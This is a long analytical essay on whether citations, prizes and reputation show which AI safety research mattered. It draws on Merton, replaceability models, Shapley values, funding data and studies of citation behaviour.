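# Do Prizes, Citations and Reputation Show Which AI Safety Research Mattered?

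## How science gives credit, and how AI safety research is funded and published

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse a system or because the system pursues something its makers did not intend. Philanthropists expect to put well over a billion dollars into it in 2026. Grantmakers, and researchers choosing what to work on next, have to judge which earlier work was worth doing. They can easily look up how much recognition the work received, meaning the credit that others give to research and its authors through citations, prizes, votes and reputation, and through the jobs and grants that follow. It is much harder to find out what difference the work made, compared with what would have happened without it.

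### Citations, prizes and reputation

A citation is a reference in one published work to another. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), the American sociologist Robert Merton wrote that citations have a practical function and a symbolic one. They let readers find and check the source, and they record that an idea belongs to someone else, giving that person what Merton called a "pellet of peer recognition". A citation gives this recognition even when the citing author thinks the claim is wrong. Citations are distributed very unequally. Merton reports a count by Eugene Garfield covering about nineteen million articles in the physical and biological sciences between 1961 and 1980. Only 0.3% of them received more than a hundred citations, and 58% of those cited at all were cited exactly once.

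Prize committees single out a few people or papers from a large field, and they see very little of what scientists do. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* points out that science has no other appointed judges, and that the vast majority of work gains its standing slowly, as scientists credit one another in papers and at meetings. Prizes and this gradual credit together form a scientist's reputation, which is the general opinion in the field of how good they are.

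Scientists give their results away and nobody pays them by the paper, so recognition largely takes the place of a price. Merton held that the other outward rewards of science, including income, promotion, and access to staff and equipment, derive from recognition. For example, a hiring committee without the time or expertise to read a candidate's papers can still see who cited and co-authored them. The job then brings students and a laboratory, which produce more papers for the next grant application.

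Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a post from the field's largest philanthropic funder, describes an initial $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving introduces him as a recipient of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and approved the grant twelve days after the first conversation. It is hard to imagine an unknown mathematician getting approval that quickly, though this doesn't prove that the medal decided the matter.

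### Who gets the credit

The priority rule gives credit for a discovery to whoever made it first. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) discusses the philosopher Michael Strevens's version, in which scientists are rewarded only for achievement, not for effort or talent, and only the first discovery of a thing counts as an achievement. Strevens argues that the rule is efficient because scientists weigh a project's chance of success against the credit they could expect from it, so some leave the most promising line of work to others and try a less crowded one. Scientific American sets out an economic defence, that the prospect of credit gives discoverers a reason to publish even though competitors can then freely use their knowledge. But the winner-take-all race for credit can also encourage secrecy and sloppy practice.

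The rule gives a scientist who beats a rival by a week as much credit as one who is twenty years ahead of everybody. This is awkward for anyone who cares about the difference a result made.

Credit also doesn't always reach the right person. Rubin and Schneider argue that prestige accumulates as individual scientists, not a central body, each credit the person they believe came first. That is often the person whose name they learned with the idea. The checkerboard model of residential segregation, a standard teaching example in the social sciences, is named after Thomas Schelling. James Sakoda had published a more general model one issue earlier in the same journal, and it dated back to his dissertation some twenty years before. Nobody cheated, but Schelling then wrote a book that took his ideas to a much wider audience.

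Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), described a more regular distortion, in which scientists with considerable reputations receive more recognition for a contribution than unknown scientists receive for a comparable one. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given". He saw it mainly in joint papers by scientists of unequal standing and in discoveries that two people make independently. In both cases the contributions are roughly equal, so a gap in credit can't simply reflect a gap in quality.

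Merton's evidence came largely from interviews that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had held with Nobel laureates. He thought their testimony credible because they were describing a bias in their own favour. Such interviews can show that the effect occurs but not how large it is, so later studies had to measure its size. The paper is itself an example of the effect, because it appeared under Merton's name alone, and he later conceded that he had drawn on Zuckerman's material so heavily that she should have been a co-author.

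The same 1968 paper introduced the "forty-first chair". The French Academy has only forty seats, so it has always left out people as good as its members, among them Descartes, Molière and Proust. Merton applied the phrase to scientists who match the Nobel laureates but have no prize, such as the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev and Oswald Avery, whose group showed that genes consist of DNA. He attributed some of these omissions to bad judgement, but most to good periods producing more first-rate work than there are prizes. By his account, Nobel committees seldom honour poor work. If so, a prize is fair evidence that work was good, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that it was not.

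### What AI safety research produces

People usually contrast safety research with capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable or more useful. Safety research produces various kinds of work.

Some AI safety research produces training methods, and some produces tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Other research produces interpretability tools, which let researchers look inside a model. One of these tools, the sparse autoencoder, splits the numbers a model computes into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic.

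Some of the field's products are arguments about a risk. In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the argument that a machine with no aim except to make paperclips might, if capable enough, turn everything within reach into paperclips. An argument has no code for others to run, so any effect it has comes through the people it persuades. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how the field organises itself, notes that many of today's prominent researchers credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky with their decision to join. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of the field, and his writings include a very long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, whose influence on these decisions would not appear in a citation index.

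Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that matters most for judging past work, trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The developers then adjust the original model by trial and error so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original. The score estimates what raters prefer, which is not always what is true or safe.

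### Who does the work and who pays for it

AI companies, nonprofits and universities all do safety research, but the universities' share has shrunk. According to Transformer, the main reasons are that training a leading model takes more computing power than a university can buy, and that many researchers believe they must join a company to work on the newest systems. The nonprofits Redwood Research and Apollo Research try to combine an academic's freedom with a company's pace, while METR, also a nonprofit, was founded specifically to test leading models.

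Companies pay their own safety teams. Most of the outside money comes from a short list of philanthropic funders, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, gathers what they disclose. Many of its figures are best guesses. The largest seven look like this:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
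| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | More than a dozen pooled donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

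Funding from all thirteen funders in the bulletin totals about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for a little over half of the 2026 total. Funding is more concentrated than that share suggests, because Moskovitz backs the funders in three of the seven rows. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain of the large ones. The foundation names "AI resilience" as one of three priority programmes, but by November it had not published a list of the grants it was finalising in June.

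Coefficient Giving's count is narrower than Manifund's, covering technical safety, security and the training of new people. It also rose, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and is on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will research alignment, or how to get AI systems to act as people intend.

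Governments and chip makers contribute too. Manifund lists a joint programme of the American agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, with awards of about $1.5 million each. It also lists Nvidia's promise of $250 million worth of computing time over five years for research in Britain.

Very few people decide where this money goes. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Someone who places that much money that quickly has little time to trace what an applicant's earlier papers led to, so the obvious shortcut is to rely on the applicant's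 reputation and track record.

It would have been a poor guide to at least one grant that the funder now counts among its best. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first payment of $250,000, in 2019, to a side project by students connected with Stanford. The project became MATS, a training programme that began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes cohorts of around a hundred, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The funder chose this example from its own successes, and the letter doesn't count the side projects that failed.

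### Why the results are hard to score

If no catastrophe comes, safety research may have averted it, or the danger may have been small all along, and nobody can rerun history to find out. The same letter's list of the funder's biggest successes reflects this difficulty. For global health, Coefficient Giving claims more than 100,000 lives saved, an estimate of an effect on the world. For AI safety, it claims to have supported people who went on to do "field-defining work", which describes their standing within a field and is therefore another form of recognition.

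Safety work can also speed up AI development. A method that makes a model do what its user wants removes one source of danger, but it also makes the model a better product, which brings in revenue that pays for the next, more capable model. People disagree about whether RLHF's safety benefits outweigh the harm from this acceleration, and in principle even a widely admired safety result could do more harm than good.

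AI safety researchers post preprints (papers released before peer review) or write for LessWrong, a community web forum, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. One reason is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, once collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual venues, including that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

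That can send credit to the wrong people. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods. Under the priority rule the earlier authors should get the credit, but a community that doesn't read their work will give it to whoever posted on the forum.

Some results are never published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts for unflattering implications, and that this review affected which projects people started. This is one anonymous account of one company, but Transformer also reports that OpenAI and DeepMind both tightened their limits on publication from around 2022. To the extent that they did, the public record of safety research leaves out work for reasons unrelated to its quality.

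Funding is no more reliable as a sign of what researchers think is important. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which tracks 18 research directions through 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026, finds that funding and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to lag the other by years.

If two results have equal recognition, how different can their effects on the world be?

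## What the counterfactual value of a research result is

Two results can have the same number of citations and benefit their users equally, yet one can have made about ninety times as much difference as the other. This happens when other researchers would soon have found the less important result anyway.

The counterfactual value of a piece of research is the value of the world with it minus the value of the world without it. In *Shapley values*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2019) applies the same subtraction to a person or organisation. The world without the work is hard to estimate because other people would have acted differently. In one of Sempere's invented examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. Had it spent nothing, the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets, money that it instead spent on something half as useful. The foundation's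 counterfactual value is therefore $1 million, minus the $500,000 of nets that people would have received anyway, plus $250,000 for the good the department did elsewhere, or $750,000. This figure can't be calculated from the foundation's accounts alone. The same reasoning applies to a safety grant that another funder would have partly covered.

### A discovery brings information forward

The difference a research result makes is often one of timing. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a discovery as an act that makes information available earlier. Its value is the value of having the information sooner, which may be far less than the value of the information itself. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's notes on that chapter, earlier answers matter little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, and later people or machines will probably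 be better equipped to find them. Earlier answers do matter a lot for AI safety.

Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal proves the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. He calls this harsh and takes a milder view. An early solution can be very valuable if somebody uses it at once, or if it supports further work that is important and urgent. Otherwise, a mathematician who solves a famous problem a year before anyone else would have gives the world the answer a year sooner, and might have done more good on a different problem. One member of the reading group asked why Fields medallists shouldn't move into AI safety. Coefficient Giving is now paying Jacob Tsimerman to arrange roughly that.

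### Putting numbers on replaceability

Suppose that, if a team had not found a result, other people would have found it at a constant rate of r per year. The chance that nobody else would have found it after t years is e^(−rt), and the average wait, which is the expected acceleration, is 1/r years. The rate r measures replaceability.

Some results matter only if they exist by a certain date. A test for dangerous abilities, for example, may be useful only if researchers have it before a company decides whether to release a model. If that decision is D years away, the team's work makes a difference only if no one else would have produced the result by then. The probability of that is e^(−rD), so a result with benefit B has a counterfactual value of B × e^(−rD).

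Take two results with equal benefits, equal citations and a deadline five years away. If others would find one of them at a rate of 1 per year, it scores e^(−5), or about 0.007. If they would find the other at a rate of 0.1, it scores e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, which is ninety times as much. The gap is smaller when the benefit doesn't hang on a single date:

| What the benefit depends on | r = 1 | r = 0.1 | Ratio |
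|---|---|---|---|
| Having the result at year five (chance that others would have missed it) | 0.007 | 0.61 | 90 |
| Using it throughout the five years (expected extra years of use) | 0.99 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Having it sooner, with no deadline (expected acceleration in years) | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The middle row comes from the formula (1 − e^(−rD))/r, which counts only the head start that falls before the deadline.

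The ratio of ninety also depends on how far away the deadline is. It falls to about 2.5 if the deadline is one year away and rises to about 8,100 if it is ten years away. Within a single year, there is a 37% chance that nobody else will produce even the easily replaced result. So a funder who expects the critical decisions next year has less reason to worry about replaceability than one who expects them in the 2030s.

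Nobody knows r exactly, but cases where several teams independently found the same thing give some evidence. A funder who is unsure should average the scores, not the rates. If r is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, the average score is 0.31. Putting the average rate of 0.55 into the formula gives 0.06, about a fifth of that. Most of the expected value comes from the possibility that r is 0.1, meaning nobody else was close to the result.

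### Where the model fails

The rate is rarely constant, because better tools and more researchers make a discovery easier over time, as Bostrom's remark about better-equipped successors implies. If r rises from 0.1 to 1 after two years, the chance that others would have missed the five-year deadline is 0.04, compared with 0.61 if r stays at 0.1. A result that looked far ahead of its time when it was published may therefore have had only a short head start.

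Other people may also produce something that provides most of the same benefit. David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* gives the example of the Oxford–AstraZeneca, Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna Covid vaccines, which Western regulators authorised in December 2020. In hindsight, each seems to have had a tiny counterfactual value, because the world would still have had the other two. Manheim concedes that the example isn't perfect, because a third vaccine meant more manufacturing. Similarly, if a rival technique would provide 80% of a safety method's benefit, the method adds only the remaining 20%, even if nobody else would ever have found it.

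An early result also changes what other people do next. *Superintelligence 29* describes replaceability as a complicated rearrangement of who works on what and when. If someone solves a problem, the person who would have solved it later works on something else, which a third person might otherwise have done. These changes can add a good deal of value that e^(−rD) leaves out, but they can also subtract some. If the first workable method becomes the standard, researchers may never develop a better one that would have appeared a year later, and that loss continues past the date when others would have caught up.

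The philosopher Alan Hajek raises a more basic objection in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. He argues that judging actions by comparing all their consequences with those of the alternatives relies on "a startling metaphysical presupposition" about counterfactuals. One version of the worry is that there may be no fact about exactly what would have happened. The model requires somewhat less than such a fact, only a probability that someone else would have found the result in time. It doesn't help with the very long-run effects of research, which hardly anyone can predict.

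### Value and credit come apart

Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so Sempere gives each a counterfactual value of 0. It is odd that these values add up to 0 when calculus is so useful. When several people contribute, counterfactual value is also called marginal value, which is the difference one person makes given what the others do or would have done.

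The opposite happens when a result needs two teams, perhaps one to invent a method and one to collect the data. If either team were missing, there would be no result, so each team's marginal value equals the full value of the result. The two marginal values add up to twice the value the world received.

The Shapley value avoids both outcomes by averaging how much a participant adds on joining, across every possible order in which the participants could join. For two teams, A's share is V(A) + ½[V(A and B) − V(A) − V(B)], which is what A could achieve alone plus half of whatever the two gain by combining. If the result is worth 1 and either team could have produced it alone, A's share is 1 + ½(1 − 1 − 1) = ½. If both teams are necessary, A's share is 0 + ½(1 − 0 − 0) = ½.

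*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) lists four properties that only this rule satisfies together. The shares sum to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and shares from separate projects add up.

Replaceability still lowers a Shapley value, but by less than it lowers a marginal value. Sempere imagines an organisation with a post that produces 100 units of value and three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation's marginal value is 100 and its Shapley value is 75. Each applicant's marginal value is 0 and their Shapley value is about 8.3. The two applicants who don't get the job have the same Shapley value as the one who does, so it doesn't show who did the work.

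### Parfit's objection and Sempere's reply

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argues against a simpler way of dividing credit, in which everyone who takes part claims an equal share of the total. He imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform are enough to save them, and four are ready to go. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people alone. Under equal shares, the fifth person would get credit for twenty lives by joining and only ten by acting alone. But the four would have saved the miners anyway, so if the fifth person joins them, the ten others die and no additional miners are saved.

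In another case, all four available rescuers are needed to save a hundred people, but one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the hundred, or twenty-five lives, that rescuer should leave, and fifty more people die than if that rescuer had stayed. Parfit concluded that the act that benefits people most is the one that leads to the greatest benefit overall, whoever else was involved. On this view, each of the four can say that they saved a hundred lives with the others' help, and Parfit saw no problem in the sum coming to four hundred.

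Shapley shares do better than equal ones here because they account for what each person could have done alone. On Sempere's inputs, the right act gives the rescuer the larger share in both cases. The fifth rescuer's share is 28 lives for leaving and 26 for staying. For the rescuer who could save fifty people elsewhere, it is 62.5 for joining the others and 50 for leaving.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a harder case for Shapley values, which Sempere quotes and answers in the 2020 essay. One project needs $1,000 from each of two donors and produces 15 units of value. Either donor could instead spend $1,000 alone and produce 10. If the other donor has already paid, the choice is between adding 15 and adding 10. A simple Shapley calculation credits each donor with only 7.5 for the joint project, so a donor who follows it chooses the 10 and produces 5 fewer units of value. Ord suggested treating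 decisions that others have already made as fixed, and sharing credit only among people who are still deciding. Sempere replied that this rewards people for committing early to a project they favor to pull in other donors' money. That danger is real among funders who deal with each other every year, but much smaller when someone is judging a single finished paper.

Sempere argues that Shapley values help people coordinate. For example, twenty people can either work on a joint project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. If they maximise marginal value, they all join the joint project, because each counts the full 100 as their own contribution, and they produce 100 in total. Each person's Shapley share of that project is only 5, so people maximising Shapley value would work separately and produce 200.

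*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), an essay defending Parfit, argues that the right choice in this kind of example depends on what the others would do. If the other nineteen people will stay with the joint project regardless, the twentieth would wreck it by leaving, and so should stay. If one departure would send everyone off to their own projects, leaving brings the total to 200 and has the higher marginal value. I think this reply works, but only if people know how the others would react, and funders often don't.

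Parfit changed his mind about how to handle groups. In 1984 he held that an act that makes no difference alone can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, as when two gunmen shoot the same victim at the same moment. Likewise, a person ought to do some acts because they belong to a set that together benefits people. He withdrew this view in a draft paper, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), writing "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He now held that people should do whatever has the best expected outcome on their evidence, including evidence about each other, though he admitted that this sometimes leaves a group with a worse result than it could have had. The new view still doesn't support crediting each member with an equal share of the group's result.

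### Which measure to use for which decision

A commenter on the 2026 essay points out that dividing credit fairly and deciding what to do are different problems. Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from using one number for both problems.

A researcher choosing a project, or a funder considering a grant when other funders' plans are settled, should use expected counterfactual value. Before the vaccine trials, nobody knew which candidates would work. Manheim supposes three teams, each with an independent 50% chance of success, so each has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. He worries that if success were worth just three times the minimum return a funder requires, every funder would multiply that value by 12.5% and decline, even though funding all three teams would give an 87.5% chance of at least one success.

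A commenter replied that the 12.5% is correct only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead. Funders who are all still deciding should talk to each other and compare the total net gain from each joint plan. If success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2, the expected net gain is 2 with one team or two, and 1 with three. Shapley values don't show how many teams to fund. With three teams, each team's share of the net gain is 1/3, but as Vasco Grilo noted in the same discussion, a positive share only shows that taking part is better than doing nothing.

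Shapley values are better suited to dividing a prize among contributors. Paying each contributor their marginal value would cost twice the total value when two teams were both necessary, and would pay nothing when either would have sufficed. Paying by marginal value also invites abuse. Ozzie Gooen, commenting on Sempere's work, imagined one person causing a harm that an accomplice then repairs. The first person's marginal value is 0, because the accomplice would repair the harm anyway, while the accomplice can claim the full value of the repair, and the two can repeat this indefinitely.

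Shapley shares have faults of their own. They depend on who counts as one participant, so if one of two essential teams splits into two teams that are both essential, its combined share rises from a half to two thirds. They also ignore effort. Sempere compares a man who only phones a donor about a project with a woman who phones the same donor and then provides half the money and labour herself. If the project needed both the caller and the donor, each caller gets the same share.

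To judge a grantmaker's skill, we have to consider the evidence they had at the time. In an example from Parfit's 1988 draft, ten miners are all in one of two shafts, with equal probability. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft, closing another saves all ten if they are in the second, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third is clearly the right choice, although one of the other two will always turn out to have been better. A funder can likewise make a good grant that achieves nothing, or a careless one that turns out well. But to compare how much past papers mattered, we should start from the counterfactual value of what actually happened.

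### Why safety work can have negative value

The counterfactual value of a result can be zero or negative. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld, and make it freely available. If the first release does all the damage, no one person's release makes a difference, because the other nine would have gone ahead anyway. Replaceability therefore reduces the blame for a harmful result just as it reduces the value of a useful one. Shapley values instead divide the harm equally among the ten people.

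Safety research can do harm by making a dangerous system look safe enough to release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 20% chance of releasing a system, which has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if released. The overall risk is 2%. Safety work halves the chance of catastrophe after release to 5%, but the company, which would bear only part of the harm, becomes 80% likely to release the system. The overall risk is now 4%. In general, work that halves the danger of release lowers the overall risk only if it makes release less than twice as likely. A full account would also include the system's benefits.

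When a result does harm by speeding up AI development, as critics of RLHF argue, replaceability can change the sign of its value as well as the size. Suppose a method is worth 100 units if it exists at a deadline five years away, but does 1 unit of harm for every extra year that companies have it before then. If others would have found it at a rate of 0.1 per year, the expected benefit is about 61 and the expected harm about 4. At a rate of 1 per year, the benefit is 0.7 and the harm is 1.0, because somebody else would almost certainly have had the method ready in time and the main effect of finding it first was an extra year of faster AI development. The paper would be the same in both cases, and its citation count could not show the net harm in the second because citation counts are never negative.

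## What citation counts measure

A funder could use citation counts if they tracked how much people benefited from the work (B in the formula above), even though they don't measure harm or replaceability. Whether they track this benefit depends on why researchers cite each other.

### Why researchers cite

Anyone who judges research by citations assumes that authors cite a work because they used it. In *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, Bornmann and Leibel (2025) call this "knowledge flow" and review how often it happens. In the studies they cover, up to half of citations are perfunctory, meaning the cited work made no real contribution to the paper, and up to 40% are persuasive, meaning the author mainly wanted to lend weight to an argument. Most estimates of the share of citations with some error, such as a source that doesn't support the claim, fall between 10% and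 20%. These figures can't be added together because the studies define their categories differently.

These errors can be biases, which always push in the same direction, or random noise. For example, medical researchers tend to cite statistically significant results and ignore the rest, which makes treatments look more effective than they are. With noise, two authors who drew on the same earlier work may make different choices about citing it, and one author may choose differently after having more time to read.

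Bornmann and Leibel show how citation counts can mislead with an invented example in which ten papers could cite five earlier works. All ten papers drew on work A, but only six cite it. Five drew on work B, but seven cite it, and only two of those seven had used it. Five drew on work E, but only one paper cites it. B therefore has the most citations and E the fewest, although B and E were equally useful and A was twice as useful as either.

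Chance matters less as citation counts grow. If authors decided independently which papers to cite, chance would move a count of 400 by about 20 in either direction, or 5%, and a count of nine by about three, or a third. But authors copy references from each other's papers, so the true variation is larger. A funder can therefore ignore the difference between six citations and twelve. The difference between 40 and 400 is too big to be due to chance, though bias could still explain it.

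Citation counts themselves bias what gets cited. Researchers can't read everything relevant to their work, and *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes how they use a paper's status, including its citations, to decide what to read. Papers that already have attention then get more of it. Language models may strengthen this loop. In a 2025 study, Andres Algaba and colleagues asked several models to supply references that had been removed from machine learning papers, and the models' suggestions were skewed towards highly cited work even more than the original references were. The models were from the GPT-4 generation and worked from memory, so a newer model with a search tool may behave differently.

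### How much a reference influences the people who cite it

Citing authors know best whether a reference influenced them. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, emailed about 63,000 researchers who had published papers in 2015 and asked each about two references in their paper. They received 9,380 completed surveys, covering 17,154 references in 15 fields. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much each reference had influenced the research choices in their paper.

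Fifty-four percent of references had at most a minor influence, such as an extra sentence in the discussion. About 18% had a major influence, meaning the reference supplied something like a core theory or method, or motivated the whole project.

The same survey also contains the best evidence in favour of citation counts. The chance that a citation reflected major influence was 6% for a reference with one citation, 16% for one with 1,000 and 21% for one with 10,000. Critics had suspected that citations to famous papers were less likely to reflect influence, because people cite them to have a well-known name in their reference list. On these figures, one paper with 1,000 citations has influenced more research than ten papers with 100 each.

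In an experiment within the survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15% of respondents the citation count and rank of a paper they had cited before asking them to rate its quality. Seeing the count lowered ratings of papers in the bottom half of their field and made no substantial difference in the top half. The effects were small, at 0.15 to 0.23 standard deviations, but respondents had already cited the papers and could see the authors' names. People also read papers more superficially when they think less of them. So highly cited papers owe some of their influence to being highly cited, and an equally good paper that nobody noticed might have served the same purpose.

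Only about 15% of the people contacted finished the survey, and people can't always explain what shaped their decisions. The question also covered only influence on research choices. An author can accurately report that a paper supplied their method even if other papers would have supplied it just as well.

### Highly cited papers and valuable inventions

Patents offer a way to check whether the papers scientists cite most also matter outside science. Poege, Harhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Science quality and the value of inventions*, matched 4.8 million patent families, each covering one invention, with 43 million scientific publications. They ranked publications by citations from other scientists in the first three years, so a successful patent is unlikely to have caused the citations.

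Patents almost never referred to papers in the bottom half of the ranking. They referred to about 40% of papers around the top 1%, more than 60% around the top 0.1%, and about 80% around the top 0.01%. Patents that drew on the most cited science were also more valuable, as measured by citations from later patents. They received more than twice as many as patents that drew on the least cited science, which did no better than patents with no scientific references.

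Poege and colleagues found the same pattern with several other measures of a patent's value, including the stock market's reaction when the patent was granted and inventors' own estimates. The pattern also held when they left out cases where scientists or their institutions had patented their own work. Characteristics of the applicant explain about a third of the correlation, and further details of the patent explain about half. The authors think that controlling for those details may remove part of the real effect, since good science could give a patent some of its valuable features.

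Government documents and news reports also draw disproportionately on papers that scientists cite heavily. That evidence is a little weaker, because an official or journalist may pick a paper because it is famous.

This is good evidence that a paper with almost no citations differs, on average, from one in the top 1%. It helps much less with the choice funders usually face, between two well-known papers. The relationship is also weaker in computer science than in chemistry or physics. And a patent's value is mostly commercial, which is a poor proxy for safety. A test that leads a company to delay a release probably won't support a patent at all, while a method that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use could support a very valuable one.

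In a 2019 review, Dag Aksnes, Liv Langfeldt and Paul Wouters concluded that citations partly reflect a paper's usefulness to other scientists, but that there was no evidence that they reflect its soundness, originality or value to society. The patent results suggest that the review was too sceptical about commercial value, but later evidence has mostly supported its conclusion about soundness.

### Citations and soundness

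Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citation counts for 80 papers whose experiments other teams had repeated in three large projects. The projects covered psychology, economics, and social science published in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year.

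Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that, after the replication results came out, only 12% of citations to the failed studies acknowledged the failure. Papers citing failed work were cited about as often as papers citing work that replicated. Experts betting in advance had been able to predict which findings would hold up. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers knowingly accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting.

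The press release wrongly said that papers that can't be replicated are cited "153 times more". *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post that borrows the paper's title, points out that 153 is a difference in the number of citations, not a multiple. A commenter on the post offers a simpler explanation for the citation gap than lax reviewing. Surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention, so the gap would appear even if reviewers treated every paper alike.

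Carol Ting, whose letter prompted the post, objects to calling a paper replicable or nonreplicable based on whether a single repeat reached statistical significance. A much larger project has since shown that the replication rate depends heavily on how success is judged. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 claims from 164 papers, of which 55% replicated by the usual significance test. When the same team applied thirteen methods of judging success, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

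Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that the citation gap is small and not significant in the psychology project alone. I would not conclude from 80 papers that unsound work gets more citations in general. The finding that a failed replication barely reduces a paper's citations is more secure. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, found the same for critical comments published in the American Economic Review between 2010 and 2020. Hardly anyone cited the comments, and the original papers were cited at the same rate as before, even when a comment had identified a substantive problem. The critics and the original authors often still disagreed about whether the finding held.

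All of this evidence comes from social science, and machine learning may differ because researchers can often rerun an experiment by downloading the code. But to judge whether a safety result is true, a funder should look for someone who has rerun it and ignore its citation count.

### Late recognition and forgotten sources

Some papers get few citations for decades. In 1958 the chemists William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphite oxide. The recipe became very popular only after physicists isolated graphene in 2004 and many laboratories needed a way to make related materials. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues searched 22 million papers for such "sleeping beauties". For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the first year to its citations in its most-cited year, then added up how far its yearly citations fell below that line, giving more weight to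 years with few citations. They found no sharp boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional.

When good work is ignored at first, early citations can understate its quality without necessarily understating the difference it made. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900, when three botanists reported reaching similar results on their own. If they really had, biology would have had the laws in 1900 without Mendel, and almost nobody had used his work in the 34 years before that. When a safety result has to be in use by a certain date, each year it goes unread leaves less time to apply it.

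An idea can also lose citations because it succeeds, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Nearly every modern AI model learns by some form of gradient descent, a method of improving an answer through small downhill steps, which the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described in 1847. Hardly any people who train models cite Cauchy, and most wouldn't know there was anyone to cite. A safety practice that becomes routine at every company could lose its citations in the same way, and much faster.

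### What conference counts include

Citation counts have problems specific to AI safety, and the first is deciding which papers count as safety papers. The three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. Using titles and abstracts, a language model labelled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

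The safety papers include 657 on interpretability and 457 on training for alignment. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, in which a model hides its actions or goals. Nine are about control, meaning safeguards that should work even if a model tries to get around them. Five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it.

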